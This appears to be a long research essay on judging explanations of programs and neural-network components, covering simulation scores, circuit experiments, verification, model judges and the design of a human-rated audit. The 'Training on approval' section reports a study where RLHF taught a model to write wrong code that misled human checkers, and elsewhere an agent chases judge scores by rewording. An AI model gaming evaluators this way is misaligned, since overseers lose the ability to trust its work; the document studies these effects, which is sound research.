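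Still, the round trip was better than asking GPT-4 for a rating directly. Those ratings had almost no positive relationship with people's, and GPT-4 rated both padded MicroRTS programs as more interpretable than the originals.

The main weakness of the test is that two language models may share knowledge that a human reader lacks. If an explanation says that a program "uses the sieve of Eratosthenes", a model can rebuild a program that lists prime numbers, but a reader who has never heard of the sieve can't. An explanation can also pass without describing the mechanism at all. From "this returns the sign of a number", a model could write a correct sign function and get a perfect score, though the reader would learn nothing about the carry. In a stricter version, a second model could see only the mechanism, not the function field, and have to predict what deleting negx would do.

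Bashir and colleagues accept that GPT-4's knowledge may not match the user's. They also warn against training a system to raise the score, because the explainer could learn to pass the program to the reconstructor in a form that people can't read.

### Testing explanations against a network

Researchers can check a dossier that explains a neural network by comparing it with the network itself. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) did this for neurons in a version of GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of when each neuron was active, then used the explanation alone to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word fragment in a set of passages. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations scored at least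 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

Even the high scores were unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, used new phrases to test 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons responded to only 64% of the phrases that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of the phrases that the neurons responded to. One neuron was explained as "days of the week" but did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence.

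Simulation scoring can miss such errors because it uses only ten passages, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose an explanation says "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to 2000. The five strong passages can't reveal the mistake. If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random ones does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score. Vague wording makes errors even harder to find. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", and it is unclear which foods would count against that one.

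A correct prediction shows only that a neuron's activity correlates with certain words. The network may not use that activity for anything. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the neurons' values. Suppose the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons selected because their activity closely tracked the relevant words had far more effect, but producing that effect required changing hundreds of them. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

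An intervention can miss a component that matters if another component can do the same job. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studied how a network about the size of GPT-2 small chooses between single and double closing quotation marks. The network still got 1,256 of 1,280 answers right with the two attention heads in the selected circuit switched off, but only 710, little better than guessing, with the whole circuit switched off.

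Language models can also design the interventions. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HYVE, a system that explains one circuit component at a time. HYVE observes the component, proposes a role for it, then writes and runs an experiment to test the proposal. If the result contradicts the proposal, HYVE makes another, up to a limit of three.

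Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 circuits with 163 components. They used small networks trained to follow known programs, so they knew the right answers. HYVE had to give each component one of five role labels and describe the circuit's task. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 44% of the time.

| Language model | Correct labels | Correct task descriptions | Correct task descriptions without experiments | Code that ran without errors |
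|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 65% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 69% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 25% | 24% | 62% |

The experiments raised the share of correct task descriptions by 1 to 14 percentage points. They might have helped more if the models had been better at both planning and coding. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest experiments, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its plans were weaker.

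A successful experiment may also test only part of a claim. In one model's explanation of a spam-detecting circuit, a component combines information from earlier words. The model's planned experiment would have tested whether the component affected spam detection, but not whether the component used earlier words. The component only recognises words such as "free" and "offer", so the experiment could have succeeded and supported a false explanation.

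HYVE's performance on these small networks poorly predicted its performance on an ordinary language model. Khan and colleagues also tested it on ten components that Llama 3 uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions fully correct, but only one of Gemini's. Gemini often mistook signals that merely accompanied the answer for causes of it.

### Rival explanations and random networks

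Two different explanations can do equally well on all these tests. Mahale measured how much explanations of one GPT-2 behaviour depend on the analyst's choices. The behaviour was continuing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices, such as how to switch components off and how to score a circuit, using only options from published software and fixing the plan in advance. A simple program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers it mainly used and how many components it had.

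Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next (28%) placed it mainly in late layers.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Disagreement falls to 27% between circuits with the same number of connections. But this average includes 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections that all gave the same statement. Among circuits with ten connections, which would be the easiest to read, 45% of pairs disagreed.

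The smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, so an auditor could reasonably reject them before comparing explanations. That might not remove the disagreement, though, since it was even higher (57%) among circuits with 2,000 connections, which were presumably more accurate. The study covers only one model and one task, and it counts every combination equally, although analysts would probably choose some far more often than others.

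Agreement between analysts doesn't prove them right either. Random sets of 5,000 connections also all produced the same statement, because sets that large touch every component, which leaves only one possible statement.

Researchers can use random networks to test how well explanations score when a network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomised models' activations. A language model explained each feature the autoencoders found, and the researchers tested whether it could use the explanation to recognise the words that activated the feature. In many settings, explanations for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, though the gap was clearer for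 the smallest models.

The explanations of random networks may well have been correct. Many features in those networks responded to just one or a few words, a pattern that is easy to describe. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes anything the network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test, named after a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish. Researchers apply the same explanation method to B random networks and count the number, k, whose explanations fit at least as well as the real one. The probability of a fit this good by chance is then estimated as

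p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If four of 99 random networks fit at least as well, p is 0.05. A low p makes it unlikely that the method is describing random computation, but it doesn't rule out a better explanation of the same network.

A good fit may also depend on the text used for the test. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests explanations of single weights on new text. A few per cent of the weights in ordinary networks passed on one sample, but almost none still passed when researchers repeated the test on resampled text. Many weights still passed in networks with most connections held at zero.

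### Proving that a program is correct

When a program has a specification, a computer can check the program against it directly. The sign program accepts 4,294,967,296 inputs, and testing all of them at 100 million a second takes 43 seconds. A complete test would catch the one input for which the dossier predicts a wrong answer if neg replaces negx. A test of a million random inputs has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that input.

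Testing every input soon becomes impractical. Massalin's program for the larger of two numbers accepts 2^64 pairs, and testing them all would take about 5,800 years at the same speed. Instead of trying each pair, a solver turns the program and the specification into formulas, then either proves that they agree on every input or returns a counterexample. Neither method can detect a wrong specification. For example, the sign program would still pass if the user had wanted small readings to count as zero.

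Solvers can test explanations of neural networks too. In one of Somani's experiments, a proposed program agreed with a circuit on every example in a data set. The solver then found a three-symbol input, `!"!`, for which the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one.

Somani had difficulty finding a small circuit that was always right. On a bracket-matching task, the first circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts, and a second, selected on more data, was right on 255 of 256. The only circuit the search found that scored 512 out of 512 used all 144 of the network's attention heads, so it was barely simpler than the full network.

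For quotation marks, Somani altered the network to make it easier to verify. Like Hayes and colleagues, he replaced attention heads with programs. He then adjusted only the weights that carry the programs' results, so this could not create a new route around the programs. The final circuit has three connections and is right on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

Somani also proved that small disturbances inside the network can't change these answers. Each quotation mark's score is a weighted sum of the same list of numbers, plus a constant. Let m be the amount by which the right mark's score exceeds the wrong one's, and let uᵢ and vᵢ be the weights of the two marks. If no number in the list changes by more than ε, m can shrink by at most ε × Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|. The answer is therefore safe exactly when

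m > ε × Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|

This held for every prompt with ε = 0.01. The checks took 67 seconds in total and cover infinitely many disturbances, which a list of test cases could not. But the proof applies only to the altered network and the listed prompts. Somani does not claim that the original network works the same way, and reports a counterexample outside the list.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the guarantee to changes in the input. They feed the same image to a network and to a circuit taken from it, then use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set amount when the image changes slightly. In their experiments on image models, circuits that researchers had checked only on sample images could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

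Even an exact match can leave several explanations standing. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy network with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. It combines the results of six parts with exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and the result is always y. Each of these smaller circuits also returns y for every input:

- one part that returns y
- one part that returns x and one that returns "x or y, but not both"
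- one part that returns y and two that both return x

The third circuit looks minimal because removing any single part breaks it, but it still works if both copies of x are removed together. The second circuit breaks if any part or combination of parts is removed. A verifier would accept all three circuits, so we can't use it to decide which one to call the explanation.

### Does a verified program need to be understood?

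One argument for relying on verification is that people can use a program without knowing how it works. Someone who needs the sign of a number has to know what the program returns, but not what happens to the carry. A complete test is also a better reason to trust the answers than an explanation, because it would catch any wrong answer, whereas Massalin studied the program closely and still explained one step wrongly. In the Busy Beaver proof, readers only need to understand a 121-line file, because Coq checks the rest. Compact proofs likewise guarantee a network's accuracy without anyone reading its millions of operations.

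Developers can also change the program without understanding it. If small readings should count as zero, for example, they can change the specification, run the search again and verify the new program, rather than work out how to edit the old one.

Someone still has to get the specification right and notice when it stops being right. Suppose a computer has verified the locker program against the list of lockers open to visitors. When the locksmith repairs locker 10, the program still matches the list, and the check will keep passing until someone remembers why locker 37 was an exception. Understanding also helps people decide what to do with inputs that nobody has verified. For Somani's circuit, those are all inputs beyond the 1,280 verified prompts.

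The argument for understanding is even stronger for programs extracted from neural networks, because the network is the specification, mistakes included, and an auditor wants to know what those mistakes are. In the Breakout example, an auditor could prove that the Python program always makes the same move as the network without learning that the network ignores the bricks. Someone has to discover that by reading the program, or know to ask about it.

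Supporters of verification can reply that people should concentrate on understanding the specification, which is usually much shorter than the program. This is convincing for the sign function, which takes one sentence to specify, and for whether a Turing machine halts. It is much less convincing for a language model, because nobody can write down everything that a good answer must do. Somani could specify the choice between two quotation marks, but most of what a language model does has no specification to verify it against.

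How much a reader needs to understand therefore depends on how fully the specification captures what people want. Users of the sign program need only the function and range of validity from its dossier, provided a computer has tested every input. Readers of an extracted program also need the mechanism, because they extracted it to learn how the network works.

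## How can a rating of an explanation go wrong?

There are often too many explanations for people to check whether each one conveys the mechanism. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate explanations written by AI models. The five who worked at large technology companies said they almost always use model judges, which are language models that score text in place of a person, because human ratings take too long. One professor collects human ratings for a small part of the data and compares them with the automatic scores. Several interviewees found the scores hard to interpret, and one said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." This rule only works if the person and the model make different mistakes, because otherwise they can agree on a wrong rating.

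### High scores without reading the explanation

In a test called fuzzing, a model judge reads an explanation of a feature and a passage with some word fragments marked, then classifies whether the marked fragments fit the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features of language models, stores the results of many such tests. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a simple rule can pass these tests without using the explanation.

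For the GPT-2 features that Chen studied, each activating passage is 17 fragments long, and 91% of them have the strongest activation exactly in the middle. The ninth fragment is therefore nearly always marked. In passages that don't activate the feature, the marks almost always fall elsewhere. So the rule is to answer "yes" whenever the ninth fragment is marked. If a clue like this appears in a share a of the activating passages and a smaller share b of the others, the rule's balanced accuracy is

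½ × (1 + a − b)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of passage, so guessing scores 0.5. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, the rule would score 0.925. Across 500 features and 1,001 stored tests, the rule scored 0.979, while the language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the website's code. If the marks in the non-activating passages were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the judges could be due to chance (p = 0.16). A second rule only counts the marks, so their placement doesn't affect it. Non-activating passages have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9, and the counting rule scored 0.969.

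The simulation scores described earlier have a similar weakness. OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else correlates with the true activity at 0.227 on average, higher than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 wasn't given the order, so it can't have used this shortcut.

The fuzzing judges may not have used their shortcut either. For each of three judges, Chen found 16 passages in which the middle mark pointed to the wrong answer, and the judges got 14, 14 and 15 of them right. But they tended to do better on features where counting marks works well, so they may have used the number of marks. Chen also used a commercial model called Jev to test whether centred passages change which features score best. The ranking was similar (a correlation of 0.73) on natural passages, where the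 peak can be anywhere, and the test did not show that the shortcut had reordered the features.

Jev's average score was lower on the natural passages (0.331 compared with 0.478), although these also differed in length and mix of examples. When Chen shuffled the explanations so that each feature got the wrong one, Jev scored only 0.013 on natural passages, which is good evidence that it was using the explanations. But a small judge that Chen trained on centred passages without explanations reached 83% of the score of one trained with them. We can therefore learn little about an explanation from a score unless we also know what a judge could score without it.

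*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the judge unmarked passages, but ten of the 14 passages in each test are random. If none of those activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" will be right 71% of the time.

### Good explanations with low scores

A judge can also give a low score to an explanation that people would prefer. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the two dominant scoring systems are OpenAI's simulation and Delphi, a tool from the research group EleutherAI. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project for the SPAR research programme, checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features by hand and found that 19 (38%) failed. With so few features, the true rate could plausibly be between 26% and 52%.

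- Seven explanations were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the text that activates a feature and missed that the feature is mainly about predicting the next word.
- Three were unclear or far too long. One took 89 words where 14 would have done.
- Two were false. One said that a feature detects "short substrings", but it responds to fragments ending in "u".

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an AI agent that could run experiments before writing an explanation, and asked human experts to write explanations too. Model judges scored all three sets on 27 features. In detection, the judge decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. The embedding score needs no judge, because it compares the meaning of the explanation with the meaning of the passages numerically.

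| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

For one feature, Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59%.

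Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the experts' explanations are more accurate, but that the qualifications in them confuse the judge. The experts also looked at the weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much messier than the strongest ones. The embedding scores fit this account, since the experts nearly catch up when no judge has to apply the explanation. However, Parkhamchuk and Payne call the explanations better based on the same five criteria that the experts followed when writing them, and the study did not test whether they help other people predict the features more accurately.

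The study shows more clearly the risk of improving explanations by chasing scores. On one feature, the agent reworded its explanation 45 times for a gain of about 2%, without investigating further. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept whichever scored highest beat both Delphi and the agent.

### Comparing model judges with people

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI compared automatic scores with human ones. They showed people five short passages, with no written explanation, and asked them to find the one that didn't activate the same feature as the other four. People found it 65% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its accuracy on each feature correlated closely with people's (0.84 across 56 features).

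Scores based on written explanations matched people's results less well. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection, the method *SAEBench* adapts, so detection scores account for only a quarter of the variation in people's results. The judges may still have been right, because a clear feature can have a bad explanation. Also, the human raters were the paper's two authors, who knew the test well.

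*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the kinds of mistake that people and automatic scores make. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting features of the language model Gemma 2 into five categories, labelling roughly 100 by hand. A classifier extended their labels to all 16,384 features. For comparison, an automatic method sorted features into the same categories using fixed thresholds on several measures, mostly scores from model judges. The table gives results for 233 features. The overall score gives rare and common categories equal weight, and a perfect score is 1.

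| | Thresholds | Individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.36 | 0.37–0.41 |
| Well-explained features recognised | 84% | 55–75% |
| Arbitrarily split concepts recognised | 77% | 23–44% |
| Noisy features recognised | 10% | 67–87% |

A noisy feature responds to passages that have nothing in common, so no short explanation of it can be right. Yet 58% of these features met the thresholds for being well explained. An auditor who relied on the scores would accept many of the explanations that most need to be rejected.

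The experts' overall scores are low mainly because of the classifier. The labels they made by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three experts' work raised the overall score to 0.62, mostly because human labels replaced the classifier's. Majority votes changed 21 labels, for a net gain of nine correct ones.

All these figures depend on reference labels chosen by one of the paper's authors, who first read the reasons Claude Opus 4.8 gave for its own labels. Kim and colleagues accept that the reference labels are not independent ground truth. If the author adopted one of Claude's mistakes, it would count against any expert who avoided it.

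Model-written explanations misled one of the experts in a similar way. Before looking at the passages, this expert read a summary of what three models' explanations had in common. For one feature, the summary was "missing". The expert found few matches and judged the explanations inadequate, but reversed that decision after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted" in the passages. The same thing happened with two more features. The other two experts studied the passages first and did not have this problem.

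### The feeling of understanding

People also misjudge their own understanding. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write a step-by-step explanation of how some of them work, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were generally lower, because trying to explain a device had shown people what they didn't know. Ratings dropped little or not at all for facts, procedures or stories.

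Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they can see for what they know. A short program may encourage this mistake because all of it is visible at once. Readers of Massalin's sign program can see all four instructions and may feel that they understand them until someone asks why the third is there. The original experiments used devices, so the drop in ratings could be larger or smaller for programs.

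Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, applied the idea to science in 2024. They argue, without experiments of their own, that AI tools can make scientists think they understand more than they do, and they add two related illusions. Scientists may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test, and they may believe that the tools have no point of view. Delphi illustrates the first of these two illusions. It bases its explanations only on the text that activates a feature, so someone who reads thousands of them could easily forget that some features are mainly about what comes next.

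Explanations can also increase people's trust in an answer without helping them judge it. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported experiments in which people classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The system's help improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

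Studies that ask people how well they understand something can't detect this effect. Hossain and colleagues, for instance, gave 16 people an interactive display for examining explanations of answers about images, and compared it with a spreadsheet. People rated their understanding of the explanations' quality higher with the display (median 6.5 out of 7, versus 5.5). They also reported more possible problems in ten minutes (an average of 2.4, versus 1.7), but nobody independently checked whether the problems were real.

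Averaging many ratings doesn't necessarily remove their errors. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of how harmful AI models' answers are. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Random inconsistency would have largely averaged out, but this inconsistency leaned in one direction. Projects often don't report enough for readers to notice such problems. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on training models from human feedback, most of which did not report how much their raters agreed.

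### Training on approval

Ratings become even less reliable when developers train a model to raise them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked ten students with Python experience to judge programs written by a language model before and after this training. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The trained model solved hardly any more problems, but the students approved its programs more often. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

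The wrong programs had also become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Students therefore relied more on running tests, and the programs often passed every test they wrote. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the older program was easier to reject because its mistake was in a clearly separated function, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the newer one passed 26.8%.

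The researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They used these tests as a stand-in for direct human approval because students mostly wrote simple tests. Given this reward, it is not surprising that the model learned to write programs that pass simple tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims, though they call their own evidence partial. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. The criticism does less to weaken the finding that the students accepted nearly half of the wrong programs from a model that had learned to pass simple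 tests.

### Mistakes that people and models share

When a person and a model judge both approve an explanation, how much more confident we should be depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose half of a set of explanations are wrong, and each judge approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Among the explanations that one judge approves, 25% are wrong. Among those that both approve, only 10% are wrong if the judges make their mistakes independently, but the figure is still 25% if they make exactly the same mistakes.

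People and models are likely to make some of the same mistakes when they rate explanations. They often rate from the same evidence, such as the passages that activate a feature most strongly, so both will approve an explanation that fits those passages but fails on ones that activate it more weakly. They may also accept the same plausible falsehoods. Massalin's mistaken account of negx sounds right to anyone who knows roughly what the instruction does, and a model trained on human writing may well accept it too.

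Models can also pick up people's biases in training. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research in which people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, and models trained on these preferences became more likely to agree with users. Interviewees who trust a score only when it matches their own judgment may make the problem worse, because they will tend to keep model judges that share their mistakes.

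Even a test with a right answer can mislead both people and models. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, the marks in the four activating passages show where the feature was active, sometimes on several neighbouring fragments, while the marks in the intruder are placed at random. A person or a model could sometimes spot the intruder by its scattered marks, without recognising any concept. The paper doesn't report whether this happened, but it could explain some of the agreement between people and models.

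The mistakes that people and models don't share are more useful, because one can catch the other's. People recognised most of the noisy features that the automatic thresholds missed. They can also complain that an explanation is 89 words long or relies on a term they don't know, which may not affect a model's rating. One of Kim and colleagues' experts compared two features and noticed that one responded to words starting with "sta" except "state", while the other responded only to "state". Both explanations were accurate, so a judge that scored them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

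Model judges can examine every feature in a large set and rate each one with no memory of the others. Human raters remember earlier examples and may be influenced by them, as Paulo and Belrose acknowledge about their own ratings. When a person and a model disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreements are a good place to look for mistakes. But checking only disagreements would miss the cases where both make the same mistake.

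### Performance before opinions

The best way to find shared mistakes is to give readers a task whose answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. Wen and colleagues had a much larger set of tests for each problem, without which they couldn't have counted the wrong programs that students accepted. If they had recorded only approval, the training would have looked like a success.

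Ratings can also put programs in the wrong order. In the Karel experiment described earlier, people rated TopOff as more interpretable than Seeder, but they chose the right video about twice as often for Seeder. However, the wrong videos for Seeder may have been easier to rule out.

Researchers already use tasks to score explanations of features. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people read an explanation and two similar passages, then chose the passage that activates the feature. With explanations from the best method, they were right on an average of 43.67 of 50 features, compared with 25 expected from guessing. The result would be more convincing with a comparison group that saw the passages without an explanation, since people could also be using shortcuts like those Chen found.

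The main objection to such tasks is that they are slow. At ten minutes per task, one person would need about 277 hours to do one for each of Hayes and colleagues' 1,664 programs. Rating an explanation might take one minute per program, or about 28 hours in total. This is a good reason to test a sample of the programs, but not to replace the tasks with ratings, because more ratings won't correct a mistake that most raters make.

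Tasks are also narrow. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate flat prices using a statistical model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. An audit that tested only prediction would have favoured showing people the model, even where catching mistakes mattered most. Auditors therefore have to choose tasks that match what readers will need to do, and a maintainer may need all four of the abilities that define understanding here. People can take everything into account when they rate clarity, but someone who gives an explanation 6 out of 7 hasn't demonstrated any of those abilities.

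## How should a periodic human-rated audit be designed?

No published protocol seems to exist for auditing whether people understand dossiers on generated programs. Each step below comes from another field. Nobody has tested the steps together, and most are untried on dossiers.

| Step | Borrowed from |
|---|---|
| 1. List every dossier that the result should cover | Survey sampling |
| 2. Draw a random sample, and separately pick out suspicious cases | Survey sampling and financial auditing |
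| 3. Recruit readers who resemble the intended ones | Experiments on program comprehension |
| 4. Write the tasks before anyone rates a dossier | Experiments on program comprehension |
| 5. Hide who wrote each dossier and how it scored | Medical trials |
| 6. Mix in faulty and mismatched dossiers | Laboratory controls |
| 7. Have two people read each dossier separately | Exam marking |
| 8. Fix the scoring rules and pass mark before the first reader starts | Medical trials |

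As a worked example, suppose someone had written a dossier for each of Hayes and colleagues' 1,664 attention-head programs.

### Choosing the dossiers

The organisers first have to decide what goes on the list from which the sample is drawn. Most of the attention heads use a program that the language model wrote for a different head. A program that serves 50 heads should be listed once if the audit is meant to test whether readers understand the programs, or 50 times if it is meant to test whether they understand the heads. The organisers then freeze the list and the text of every dossier, so that nobody can repair or withdraw a dossier after the draw.

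Auditors should select explanations for human rating without regard to their automatic scores. Kang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* to check their scoring system for OrderProbe, a benchmark in which language models unscramble four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and explain what they mean. They selected 1,000 explanations this way, and five people rated each one without seeing the automatic scores. This let them measure how well the scores tracked human ratings across the whole range (average rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.78). If they had checked only high-scoring explanations, they could not have found good ones that the system had marked down.

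A purely random draw may include very few dossiers from a small group, so the organisers should sample each group separately. GPT-2 and BERT have 144 heads each, TinyLlama has 704 and the Llama model has 672. A proportional sample of 176 contains only 15 dossiers on GPT-2, too few to give a useful figure for that model. Drawing 44 from each model would help, but the overall pass rate must then weight each group by its share of the list:

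pass rate = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

where N_h is the number of dossiers in group h, N is the total and p_h is the pass rate in the group's sample. If readers passed 90% of the dossiers on GPT-2 and BERT and 75% of the rest, the plain average would be 82.5%, but the correct figure is 77.6%.

Suspicious cases need their own sample. These include dossiers that failed a consistency check, drew a complaint or got very different scores from two model judges. Results from this sample must stay out of the pass rate. If readers pass 80% of 176 random dossiers and half of 40 suspicious ones, combining the two gives 74%, a figure that depends on how many suspicious cases the organisers chose.

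### Readers, tasks and the pass mark

The readers should have about the same level of knowledge as the people who will use the dossiers. In Schmid and colleagues' pilot study, students with a strong background in logic answered almost everything correctly, so testing them would have revealed little about other readers.

Each reader gets the program, its dossier and the four tasks that define understanding here: predict an output, predict the effect of a change, edit the program and find a planted fault. Readers rate the dossier's clarity only after the tasks, because attempting a task shows them what they have not understood. The organisers get the correct answers by running the program, since the answers in the dossier may be wrong.

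The tasks must also require answers that the dossier doesn't contain. The dossier on Massalin's sign program already describes the effect of deleting the third instruction, so a reader could copy that answer. A question about swapping the second and third instructions would avoid this problem, because the dossier doesn't cover that change. Yes-or-no questions are a poor choice, because a reader who guesses on four of them has a 31% chance of getting at least three right.

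One possible pass mark is three tasks out of four within 40 minutes. Whatever mark the organisers choose, they must fix it in advance, along with a rule for combining two readers' results. Suppose each reader passes 80% of the dossiers and their failures are unrelated. The pass rate is 64% if both readers must pass and 96% if either one is enough, so organisers who chose the rule afterwards could report whichever figure they preferred. The protocol here counts only the result of the reader whom the organisers randomly named first. Comparing it with the other reader's result shows how much the outcome depends on the reader.

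Some answers need judgement to score. For instance, an edited program may work on ordinary inputs but fail on a rare one, and the rules should specify whether it counts as correct. Two markers should score such answers without seeing each other's marks. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* reports strong evidence, mostly from essay marking, that some raters are much more severe or lenient than others. Neither readers nor markers should be told whether a person or a language model wrote the dossier, though they may be able to guess from its style.

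### Faulty and mismatched dossiers

A high pass rate is reassuring only if readers would have noticed a bad dossier. Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, tested this on MARICL, a system in which language models write and explain short formulas to correct another model's errors. In one experiment on protein production, they scrambled the names of the ingredients before the language models saw the data. The language models still wrote fluent biochemical explanations, even though a formula that named one chemical might use the measurements of another.

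Two human raters flagged 80 of 100 such corrections as inconsistent with the true ingredients. Three model judges flagged between 55 and 69 each. In a smaller test, the judges rated ten scrambled corrections 2.4 out of 5 for plausibility on average, compared with 3.9 for normal ones. Their readability ratings hardly differed (4.2 and 4.3), so a high readability rating is no evidence that an explanation is true.

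The human raters may have over-flagged. Rezaei and Krishnan had earlier checked five runs with scrambled names and found explanations that contradicted the true ingredients in only three runs. They regard over-flagging as the safer mistake, but in an audit it would waste a lot of effort. Suppose readers flag 80% of faulty dossiers and 30% of sound ones, and one dossier in ten is faulty. Then only 23% of the flagged dossiers are faulty. The organisers therefore have to ask readers to check sound dossiers for errors too, and count the false alarms.

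Rezaei and Krishnan's raters also scored 230 ordinary items without knowing which method had produced them. Their average ratings were within 0.3 points of the model judges' on all four parts of the rubric, which shows only that people and models had similar opinions. For one part, raters judged whether a reader could restate the formula in a sentence. An audit can test this directly by asking the reader to write the sentence. The raters were not experts in the subjects, and Rezaei and Krishnan say experts must still check whether the explanations are correct.

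The organisers can make two kinds of control dossier. One contains a planted false statement, such as Massalin's mistaken account of negx in the sign dossier. The other is attached to the wrong program, preferably one similar enough to the right one that the mismatch isn't obvious. If readers do as well on the tasks with the wrong dossier as with the right one, they are getting their answers from the program alone.

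The controls should cover different fields of the dossier, because readers may notice a wrong mechanism but miss a wrong range of validity. Kang and colleagues did something similar for their automatic scores by making six versions of each of 400 items, including one with padding and one with a contradiction. Padding lowered the score for concise information from 0.75 to 0.49 but barely affected the score for logic. The contradiction lowered the logic score from 0.89 to 0.19.

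Readers should know that some dossiers contain deliberate errors, but not how many or which ones. After the round, the organisers must remove these dossiers from the files, or someone may later rely on one.

### How many dossiers?

The size of the random sample depends on what the organisers want to find out. To estimate a pass rate p to within a margin m, 19 times out of 20, they need

n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

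dossiers from a very long list. The worst case is p = 0.5, and a margin of 7 points then takes 196. A list of only N dossiers needs fewer:

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)

For N = 1,664 this gives 176.

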